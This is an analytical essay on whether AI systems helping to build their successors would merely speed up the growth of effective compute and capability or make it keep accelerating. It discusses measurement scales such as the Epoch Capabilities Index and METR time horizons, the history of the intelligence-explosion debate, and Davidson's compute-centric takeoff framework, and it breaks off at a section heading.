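# Whether AI self-improvement changes the shape of capability growth or only its slope

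## What effective compute is, and how a slope differs from a shape

AI self-improvement means using AI systems in the research and engineering that produce later ones. Early cases were small. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions that researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a faster way of multiplying matrices in 2022. AI companies now also use AI to write code for new models and run experiments, and they talk of giving it a growing share of the work of building its successor.

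If help from AI systems speeds up research, AI progress could settle at a new, higher speed, or it could keep accelerating because each generation of systems helps more than the last. Many forecasters assume that the speed settles. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart over one year but lead to very different outcomes over five. Effective compute is the quantity usually tracked to compare them.

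### Effective compute

Training compute, T, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers raise it by using more or faster chips, or by training for longer.

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen since a base year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures it using the level of text prediction that the language model GPT-2 reached in 2019. The paper estimates that algorithmic progress had cut the compute needed to reach that level by a factor of 700 by 2026. With 2019 as the base year, A is then 700, which means it grew about 2.5-fold a year.

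Effective compute is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute in FLOP. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and then a researcher finds a method that reaches the same capability with half as much. The new method raises A from 1 to 2. If the laboratory continues to use 10²⁵ FLOP, it gets a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old method, the same gain as from doubling its chips.

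Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows the same idea on a graph of capability against training compute, where a better method shifts the whole line to the left. Epoch AI adds that the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better training data also shifts the line and may account for much of the gain. The term "software progress" covers both better methods and better data.

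### Growth rates and logarithmic axes

Quantities that multiply every year are awkward to draw on an ordinary axis because the latest year dwarfs all the others. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows tenfold every year makes a straight line on this axis, and one that grows thirtyfold every year makes a steeper straight line. The slope of the line is the growth rate, so if the growth rate rises, the line bends upwards.

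Logarithms also turn the product A × T into a sum, so the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and training compute add. As an illustration with invented numbers, if training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows twofold, effective compute grows tenfold. If AI assistance raises the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency to sixfold while training compute still grows fivefold, effective compute grows thirtyfold. If the assistance keeps getting stronger and efficiency grows eighteenfold the next year, effective compute grows ninetyfold.

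| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total growth | Line on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | straight |
| Slope change | 30 | 30 | 30 | 27,000 | straight and steeper |
| Shape change | 10 | 30 | 90 | 27,000 | bends upwards |
| Fading speed-up | 30 | 20 | 10 | 6,000 | steep, then back to the old slope |

In a slope change, the growth rate of effective compute moves to a higher level and stays there. In a shape change of the kind in the table, the rate keeps rising as capability rises. Both series reach 27,000 after three years, so the total doesn't show which change took place, and neither does a single year of faster growth. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10 one year and 30 the next, the rate may have stepped up once or may have started a continuing rise. Only the next year's factor can distinguish the two, since it would be 30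 after a single step and 90 if the rise continued.

### Effective compute over time, and capability from effective compute

A capability forecast combines how effective compute changes over time with the capability relation, the function that gives a model's measured capability from the effective compute that went into it. People often merge the two.

Take an invented index on which every tenfold increase in effective compute brings 10 points. On the old trend models gain 10 points a year. After the slope change they gain 14.8. In the shape-change series the yearly gains are 10, 14.8 and 19.5. But suppose effective compute stays on its old path while the relation becomes steeper, so that each tenfold brings 15 points. Models then gain 15 points a year, which on a chart of scores looks almost exactly like the slope change. A chart of capability by itself cannot show which link moved. (Real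 measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or the length of task that a model can complete, have complications of their own.)

The baseline assumption is that capability is f(A × T) and that self-improvement leaves the function f unchanged. Self-improvement only raises the growth rate of A from one constant to a higher one, so effective compute grows faster than it would have with hardware and human research alone. This assumption could be wrong in three ways.

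The growth rate may keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if it would happen even with human labour, chips and every other outside input held fixed. That requires the feedback from AI to outweigh the growing difficulty of further discoveries. Fast growth doesn't prove that this is happening, since a company can also grow fast by buying many chips. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can also begin to amplify one another across development cycles before any acceleration is visible.

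A growth rate can also rise without capability becoming infinite on some date. Ord shows that the two occur together in many models of self-improvement because of the equations their builders chose. If the yearly factor in the table kept tripling forever, effective compute would outgrow every exponential but still be finite at every date. Growth towards a vertical asymptote is more extreme, because the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

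The capability relation may change form, which also counts as a shape change. Epoch AI's picture of a line shifting to the left assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, and they may not be. In experiments Epoch AI cites, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a total efficiency gain above 20,000-fold, but the exact figure deserves little trust because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower. This pattern fits the distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) between compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. Where advances are compute-dependent, A depends on T, so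 it rises when T rises even if nobody discovers anything new.

If a forecaster defines effective compute as whatever compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model, then every gain in capability counts as a gain in effective compute, and the relation between effective compute and capability can never change. Suppose a new method gets as much capability from one doubling of compute as a thousandfold increase brought before. Effective compute then grows enormously when measured in the old units, but in units of the new method it grows slowly while capability per unit rises sharply. Testing the baseline assumption therefore requires estimating A separately from the frontier scores in question, for instance from the decline in the compute needed to reach a fixed, older capability. The relation can also flatten. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic efficiency could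 accelerate without capability accelerating if models reached a ceiling.

Lastly, the speed-up may fade. Some software has little room left to improve. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, if the low-level code that runs a chip already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, even a perfect AI engineer can only double that efficiency. Ord makes the more general point that exponential growth, and faster growth too, often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve that levels off. The height at which it levels off matters a great deal, though, because capability could rise by many orders of magnitude first.

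### From Good's inference to the "curve of capability"

The question predates these measures. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and he concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

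"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine's ability to design a better one doesn't determine how much better the new machine will be, or how long the next step will take. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gave a counterexample on its blog. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, as it might be if machine design has the diminishing returns seen in chess, then intelligence at time t grows like t log t, barely faster than a straight line on an ordinary axis. Good's argument would be stronger if increases in intelligence always brought proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, a premise the philosopher David Chalmers named in 2010 (quoted in Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). But even this may still fall short of an explosion, because if the rate of improvement is proportional to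 the level already reached, the result is ordinary exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", tried to say which kinds of feedback do more than that. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, starts with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year. The friend has used earnings to raise earnings, yet total earnings after t years have only gone from 100,000t to 100,500t. Reinvesting the payments, again and again, is what turns the line into an exponential. (AI progress is exponential to begin with, so the corresponding change is from a straight line on a logarithmic axis to one that bends.)

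He then applied the test to chips. Engineers at Intel already used computers to design computers. Yudkowsky guessed that giving them machines from ten years earlier or later would change the doubling time of chip technology from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen or seventeen, which makes the feedback weak. He then imagined the engineers as software running on their own chips. The first doubling takes eighteen months, and the engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine, and infinitely many doublings fit within three years. He did not offer this as a realistic forecast, and he noted that even these engineers would stall during a stretch without new ideas. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating, and that the model was "extremely stark", lacking parts that even the simplest standard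 growth models contain. Their wider argument appeared as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, "foom" being slang for a sudden runaway. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observed that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones.

Between those dates the dispute came up again on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many early arguments about AI took place. The user rwallace argued in *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* (2010) that capability generally rises by about the same amount with each doubling of resources. In rwallace's examples, an extra half a megabyte of memory in a 1980s computer felt like as big an upgrade as an extra 2,048 megabytes did two decades later, and each doubling of computing power added about the same number of rating points to a chess program. From this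 rwallace predicted that self-improvement would never yield more than steady exponential growth, and said that a closed loop showing sustained faster-than-exponential improvement would refute the prediction.

The prediction is about effective compute over time, but the chess example only concerns the capability relation, and a fixed gain per doubling doesn't determine how quickly the doublings come. One commenter, citing Yudkowsky's side of the earlier debate with Hanson, objected along these lines that rwallace had left out the feedback from better intelligence to the making of better intelligence. Rwallace answered that chip design already had such feedback and had still produced only a steady exponential. Other commenters replied that people were still doing the thinking in that loop, which tied progress to a human timescale, and that if human reasoning were no longer needed, there might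 be no other bottleneck to replace it. One commenter who worked on chip-design software added that its running time was a major bottleneck in designing new computers, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's guess about Intel. The history of chips is decent evidence about loops that include people, but much weaker evidence about the loops without people that the two sides disagreed about.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

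The term has since spread well beyond that circle, and people now use it in different ways. In a note on these definitions, METR, an organisation that measures what advanced AI systems can do, reports that some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for fully autonomous AI development. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describing both a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. Ord deliberately includes nearly everything, even cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon stop.

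The broadest definition of recursive self-improvement counts any feedback from AI progress to further AI progress, even when no AI does the research. For example, OpenAI compared training methods from 2012 and 2019 and noted that more efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same time and money. Defining the term by full autonomy has a different drawback, because autonomy does not determine the growth rate. A company could hand all its research to AI systems and see growth stay level or slow down as each further improvement became harder to find. It could also keep its human researchers and see the growth rate climb for years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, and instead ask whether the growth rate rises when outside inputs stay fixed.

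## Measuring capability and its relation to effective compute

Training compute is measured in FLOP, but capability has no natural unit. Forecasters have to pick a scale, and their choice can determine whether a chart of progress looks straight or curved. Most of the debate uses one of two scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks, into a single number. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete.

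### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful for comparing models for only a short time, because it starts out too hard for all of them and ends up too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that point, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, which can't continue past 100%.

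The ECI gets round this by linking benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ECI − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose ECI equals D should score 50%. The fit estimates the values for all models and benchmarks together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It uses no information about compute or release dates, so if ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, that is a finding about models rather than a result of the formula.

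Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (α = 0.08) and ARC-AGI (α = 0.21). A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Raw scores alone would make progress look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI.

The benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of the models. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by ten and dividing every α by ten. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them. A gain of ten points a year means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI notes that a change from ten points a year to twenty indicates faster progress.

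The formula also determines what counts as an equal step. Each ECI point adds the same amount, α, to the logarithm of the odds of success on a benchmark, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. That's a sensible definition, but others are possible. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

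### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

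Epoch AI and METR both compare a model's ability with a task's difficulty and turn the difference into a success rate. Epoch AI infers difficulty from how well various models score, while METR bases it on how long the task takes humans and treats each doubling of that time as an equal step in difficulty. The logarithm of METR's time horizon is therefore a measure of ability, like Epoch AI's ECI.

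If both scales measure roughly the same thing, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the ECI. Ho and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to about 60% of the models with known horizons and using it to predict the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

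### Straight lines, curves and breaks

The table uses that exchange rate with invented scores. In the steady case, models gain 10 points a year. In the other case, the yearly gain doubles after year 2.

| Year | Steady progress: ECI | Steady progress: horizon (minutes) | Faster after year 2: ECI | Faster after year 2: horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 | 130 | 10 |
| 1 | 140 | 40 | 140 | 40 |
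| 2 | 150 | 160 | 150 | 160 |
| 3 | 160 | 640 | 170 | 2,560 |
| 4 | 170 | 2,560 | 190 | 40,960 |

Steady progress is linear when measured in ECI points and exponential when measured in minutes. Both measures describe the same models, so whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends on which quantity someone cares about. A company that bills by the hour of human work replaced may care about minutes. A researcher who wants to predict how well models will score next year may prefer ECI points.

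The break after year 2, however, shows up on both scales. Suppose the ECI is replaced with a new scale g(ECI), where g is any smooth, increasing function. By the chain rule, the rate of progress on the new scale is g′(ECI) times the yearly gain in ECI. The ECI itself doesn't jump at the break, so g′(ECI) is the same just before and just after it. If the yearly gain in ECI suddenly doubles, so does the rate of progress on the new scale. Changing the scale therefore can't remove the break, though it can bend the lines on either side.

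A gradual bend, unlike a sudden break, can depend on the choice of scale. If g converts the old scale to the new one, the curvature on the new scale is g″ × (yearly gain)² + g′ × (change in the yearly gain). The first term can be large even when the yearly gain is constant, so changing the scale can bend a straight line or straighten a gentle bend. Anyone who claims that capability is gradually accelerating therefore has to justify the scale as well as the data. In practice, a sudden break is also hard to distinguish from a quick bend, because there are few frontier models each year and every score has an error range. The test for accelerations in Ho and colleagues' paper assumes a single break, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous.

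Algorithmic efficiency avoids part of this problem. To measure how much less compute it now takes to match GPT-2, a researcher only needs to know when a new model is as good as GPT-2. It doesn't matter what score GPT-2 gets or how far apart the scale places the models. The growth rate of effective compute can still depend on which old capability the researcher chooses to match.

### Why horizons can curve upwards when effective compute doesn't

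*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines METR's 50% horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and finds that horizons grow about fivefold with each tenfold increase in compute. If that ratio continued to hold, exponential growth in effective compute would produce exponential growth in horizons.

There is good reason to expect the ratio to change at some point. Suppose a model is as reliable as a skilled person on tasks of every length, including those that take a person years. If skilled people finish more than half of such tasks, the model's success rate never falls to 50%, so it has no finite 50% horizon. If models reach that level at some date, the horizon has to pass every finite value by then, which an exponential can't do. Growth in the horizon must therefore become faster than exponential before that date, even if effective compute keeps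 growing at the same rate.

A toy example shows how this might happen. Suppose a model makes one serious error per hour of human-equivalent work, and any error it fails to catch ruins the task. If it catches half its errors, its 50% horizon is about 1.4 hours. Now suppose that each new generation catches another ten percentage points of its errors. The horizon rises to 1.7 hours at 60%, 2.3 at 70%, 3.5 at 80% and 6.9 at 90%. The last step doubles the horizon, while the first step raised it by only a quarter. (The result depends on the assumption of equal ten-point steps. If each generation instead halved the share of errors it missed, the horizon would simply double each time.)

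So an upward bend in horizons on a logarithmic axis is weak evidence of self-improvement by itself, because it could come from the way the measure works as models approach human reliability.

The choice of success rate also matters. In the toy example, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, so both grow at the same rate, but this ratio isn't always constant in real data. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's 2026 update, one reader observed that Claude Opus 4.6's much-discussed horizon was close to the straight line through earlier models when measured at 80% success. Others suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. I would trust an upward bend much more if it appeared at both success rates.

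### What happens near the top of a benchmark

Scores near 100% carry little information about capability. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the ECI formula implies that a model needs less than one ECI point to go from 48% to 52%, but about eight to go from 95% to 99%. A few questions with wrong answer keys can therefore lower a strong model's ECI by several points. If errors in a benchmark keep every model below 100%, the formula counts the lost marks as missing capability, and progress seems to slow down.

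Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem, because nearly all models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. As better models produce more informative scores, the estimated difficulties change, which can change a model's ECI even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI reduces this problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. In November 2026 it also switched to a Bayesian version of the index, which gives better-justified error ranges, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

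Benchmark designers can't fully avoid a trade-off between precision and range. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test with a thousand questions of similar difficulty is very precise, but only for models near that difficulty. Spreading the questions over a wider range of difficulty covers more models but leaves fewer questions to measure each one.

The time horizon also has a ceiling, set by the longest tasks in METR's collection. Once a model completes almost all of them, the point where its curve would cross 50% lies beyond the data, so its estimated horizon depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's 2026 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which raised the ceiling but did not remove it. This matters for the question of slope or shape because a recent acceleration would show up in the frontier models, which both scales measure worst.

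### The evidence that capability rises with the logarithm of compute

To separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, Ho and colleagues use the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. A developer that trains small and large models with the same recipe changes compute while holding b fixed, so the slope across such a family gives k. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The values of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, in the original units of the paper. The average is 0.168.

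Cunningham and colleagues regress the ECI on the natural logarithm of training compute across the models in Epoch AI's data and get a slope of about 6.5. Doubling compute therefore goes with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points, and a tenfold increase with about 15. To express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one per cent change in another, they define capability as C = e^ECI, so that one per cent more compute raises C by about 6.5%. This figure depends on Epoch AI's choice of units, which puts GPT-5 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the gap were set at 40 points, the slope would be 13.

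The two slopes don't agree. GPT-5 scores 0.84 above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original units and 20 points above it on the current ECI. At that rate, the average k of 0.168 converts to only about 4 ECI points per e-fold increase, and the three families range from about 3 to 5. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI has since refitted the index, but the difference between the slopes is large enough to need an explanation.

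The most likely explanation is that newer models have both more compute and better methods. Fitting a line through models of different ages therefore attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. Ho and colleagues compared models within families to avoid this, whereas Cunningham and colleagues mention no adjustment for release date. So I think 6.5 is more likely too high than too low as an estimate of the effect of compute alone. A lower slope would weaken the feedback from AI to AI research, since each gain in efficiency would add less capability. But twelve models from one company are limited evidence, and Ho and colleagues can't explain why the newest family has such a low slope.

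The evidence for a roughly straight line is stronger than the evidence for any particular slope. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the relation between capability and compute looks close to straight across many orders of magnitude of compute. But most of that evidence comes from older or more open models. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, and estimates are especially uncertain for models released since 2024, the period when AI might have begun to change AI research.

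In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are cautious about extrapolating the trend because scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate compute to performance, have predicted well over limited ranges but have broken down in some cases. They conclude that steady exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear or exponential growth in capability, or anything in between. Part of that range reflects uncertainty about future models. The rest comes from the choice of scale, since the same models can show linear growth in ECI and exponential growth in time horizons.

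### What could change the relation

#### Gains that appear only at large scale

The equation above assumes that better methods raise b but don't change k. If they also raise k, they save more compute at large scale than at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) shows this pattern for the Transformer compared with the LSTM. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of that paper, efficiency in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier.

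Epoch AI attributes most of the measured gain to the move to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. The other innovations in the study added little. On this account, using a few discoveries with ever more compute produced much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries. Ho and colleagues couldn't check this because their data were too sparse to compare progress at different scales.

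Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean for self-improvement. In the usual model, capability is A × T, so better algorithms (higher A) help without limit. In the alternative, it is min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose compute (T) stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000 in both models. Raising A to 1,000 then raises capability to 100,000 in the usual model but adds nothing in the alternative, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T also rises to 1,000, capability reaches 1,000,000 in both models.

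The alternative also shows how scaling studies could mislead. Once A is larger than T, one per cent more compute raises capability by about two per cent, while more algorithmic efficiency has no effect. A researcher who measured only the effect of compute would see an unusually steep relation and might wrongly conclude that better algorithms were very valuable.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a counterargument to their own example. Researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because that was where the money and compute were going. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. I find this plausible, but that research mostly hasn't happened yet, while the evidence for scale-dependence comes from experiments, though small ones.

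#### Better data

Algorithmic improvements alone seem too small to explain the efficiency gains that people report. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs aren't very different. Better training data could account for much of the gap. For example, DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the compute.

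That 3% leaves out the compute that went into BERT. If a company trains one model with a lot of compute and then uses its outputs to train another with much less, the second model appears far above the earlier trend on a chart of capability against compute. For this reason, Ho and colleagues exclude models trained this way from their estimates of progress. Few frontier models are now trained without synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate for training, so the same problem is becoming harder to avoid.

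Better data can shift the line without changing its slope, or make it steeper. In a February 2026 essay, Epoch AI points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. But data tends to help most on tasks that resemble it. Training on a large set of programming exercises may make a model much better at programming and only slightly better at legal work, in which case there is no single relation between effective compute and capability to estimate.

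#### A new training method

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are the clearest recent example. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to frontier models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after September 2024 was a reasoning model.

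It isn't clear whether the new method raised b once, raised k, or did something the equation leaves out. Reasoning models use a lot of compute while answering, but T includes only training compute. *METR Time Horizons* suggests another explanation: reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind these models, began as a tiny part of total compute, so companies could increase it very quickly without spending much more overall. The essay predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the budget. Such a temporary steepening would look like the start of a shape change for a year or two, even if AI did none of the research.

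Scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the method follows its own straight-line trend, or what the slope would be.

#### Improvement in narrow skills

Giving each model a single score may also hide improvement in a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which is useful for improving algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. A laboratory's systems might keep getting better at speeding up training code while remaining mediocre at managing a project or advising a client. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without the wider economy accelerating to match.

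Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. They expect a narrow acceleration to include mathematics, programming and other tasks whose results are easy to check. Narrow progress could also spread. An AI system that only optimises benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost every task.

The existing measures are poorly suited to detecting the difference. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They did find signs of specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models scored worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the use of images as well as text. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it had tested six models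 on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI.

### The superelasticity

Cunningham and colleagues put all these possible changes in the relation into one term. Let ε be the percentage gain in capability from one per cent more algorithmic efficiency. With compute fixed,

growth of C = ε × growth of A

Since C is e^ECI, the growth rate of C is the number of ECI points gained per year. It can rise because algorithmic efficiency (A) grows faster or because each improvement in efficiency brings more points (a higher ε). Capability growth can therefore slow even if algorithmic progress speeds up. If A grows 10% faster than before but ε has fallen by 15%, capability grows about 6.5% more slowly.

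The superelasticity is the percentage change in ε that comes with one per cent more algorithmic efficiency, or in symbols

superelasticity = d log ε / d log A

At zero, every multiplication of A by e adds the same number of ECI points, so an acceleration in efficiency produces a proportional acceleration in capability. At −0.3, a tenfold increase in A would cut ε roughly in half, from 6.5 to about 3.3. With a positive value, capability could accelerate even if A grew at a constant rate.

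Their best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and training compute affect capability only through their product, A × T. A 1% increase in either should then have the same effect, so researchers can learn about ε from studies of compute. Those studies show a nearly straight line between the ECI and the logarithm of compute, which means the slope is nearly constant.

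But there are no direct estimates, and the assumption about A × T is the weak point. If algorithms help more at large scale, a straight line for compute no longer implies a straight line for algorithmic efficiency. In the min(A, T) example, ε drops from 1 to 0 once A exceeds T, even though compute remains just as useful.

The value of the superelasticity also depends on the scale used to measure capability. In the toy example of a model that catches more and more of its own errors, the horizon grew by a larger factor with each generation. If efficiency had improved by a constant factor each generation, the superelasticity measured on horizons would be positive, although there might be nothing unusual in the ECI. The claim that the superelasticity is near zero therefore applies to e^ECI and needs checking again for any other measure.

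I think a superelasticity of zero is a reasonable default for the ECI over the range where there are data, but it's a much weaker assumption for broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the superelasticity could be negative for broad capability. Ordinary scaling might be enough for models to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a shortage of suitable data holds them back in other practical work.

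## Building the baseline forecast from hardware and algorithm growth

A forecast in which self-improvement changes only the slope needs the growth rate of training compute, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and how much capability models gain each time effective compute grows by a given factor. The ECI gives a rough value for the third. The other two come from trends in hardware and software. The method for combining them comes from a 2023 framework, though that framework's own forecast is not slope-only.

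### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He assumed that, with enough compute, the algorithms of 2020 could have trained an AI to do every such task. His median guess for the compute required was 10³⁶ FLOP, with 10³² FLOP enough for the 20% level. The gap is a factor of 10,000, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

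This schedule, his version of the capability relation, stays fixed throughout. The forecast then becomes a matter of distance and speed, where the speed comes from

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Software is A, and the other two factors together make up T, so the growth rates add as before.

Davidson projected growth rates from the past relationship between research spending and progress. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software the figure was about 1.25 doublings, so if cumulative spending grew by 25% a year, software would improve by about 31% a year and double every 2.2 years. He expected human effort alone to increase effective compute about threefold a year on average, which would cover the factor of 10,000 in roughly eight years.

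The forecast then accounts for AI doing some of the research. If AI systems can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and double their output on each of those tasks. The AI systems can also do far more of their own half than people did, which helps until the human half limits progress. Davidson guessed that this extra AI work could multiply output by up to another factor of four, so research output would rise between twofold and eightfold. In general, if AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. That is a factor of 1.25 to 1.95 at 20%, and 4 to 64 at 75%.

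In his computer simulation, effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do, that share determines how much research gets done, and the research raises effective compute for the next round. In the best-guess run, automation shortened the crossing from about 12 years to 5. The human-only figure is 12 years because the simulation includes bottlenecks that the eight-year calculation left out. Across 10,000 runs with varied inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and 80% of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

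Growth in these simulations keeps accelerating. The median doubling time for software is 2.9 years ten years before full automation, 2.4 years with five years to go, 1.2 years with two to go and 0.2 years with one to go. Davidson's framework therefore changes the shape of growth in effective compute while keeping the relation between effective compute and capability fixed.

The slope-only baseline keeps his fixed relation and his sum of growth rates but replaces the cycle with a single step, in which AI permanently raises the growth rate of software once. This assumption is stronger than it may seem because, as Davidson pointed out, a one-off jump in research output speeds up progress only in the short term, since faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. If AI took over half of the research tasks and no more, software growth would jump and then fall back, so a lasting increase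 requires AI's contribution to keep growing.

### How fast training compute grows

In logarithms, the accounting for any year is

ln(growth of effective compute) = ln(growth of T) + ln(growth of A)

where each growth figure is the factor by which the quantity multiplies in a year. Economists break down a country's growth in much the same way, between the inputs they can count and a remainder that they attribute to technology.

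Training compute is the better measured of the two terms. Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train notable models and fits a trend to the estimates by release date. A 2024 analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues use, found that training compute had grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives 5x, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same rate and calculates that five more years of it would multiply the compute of the largest training runs by about 3,000.

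Developers have kept up this pace by using more and better chips and by training for longer. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Training time can't keep growing for long, and Epoch AI expects compute growth at the leading laboratories to slow if they come to use most of the world's AI chips. The baseline still extends the past trend in compute. The examples below use 4.5x, the middle of the historical range.

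### How fast software improves

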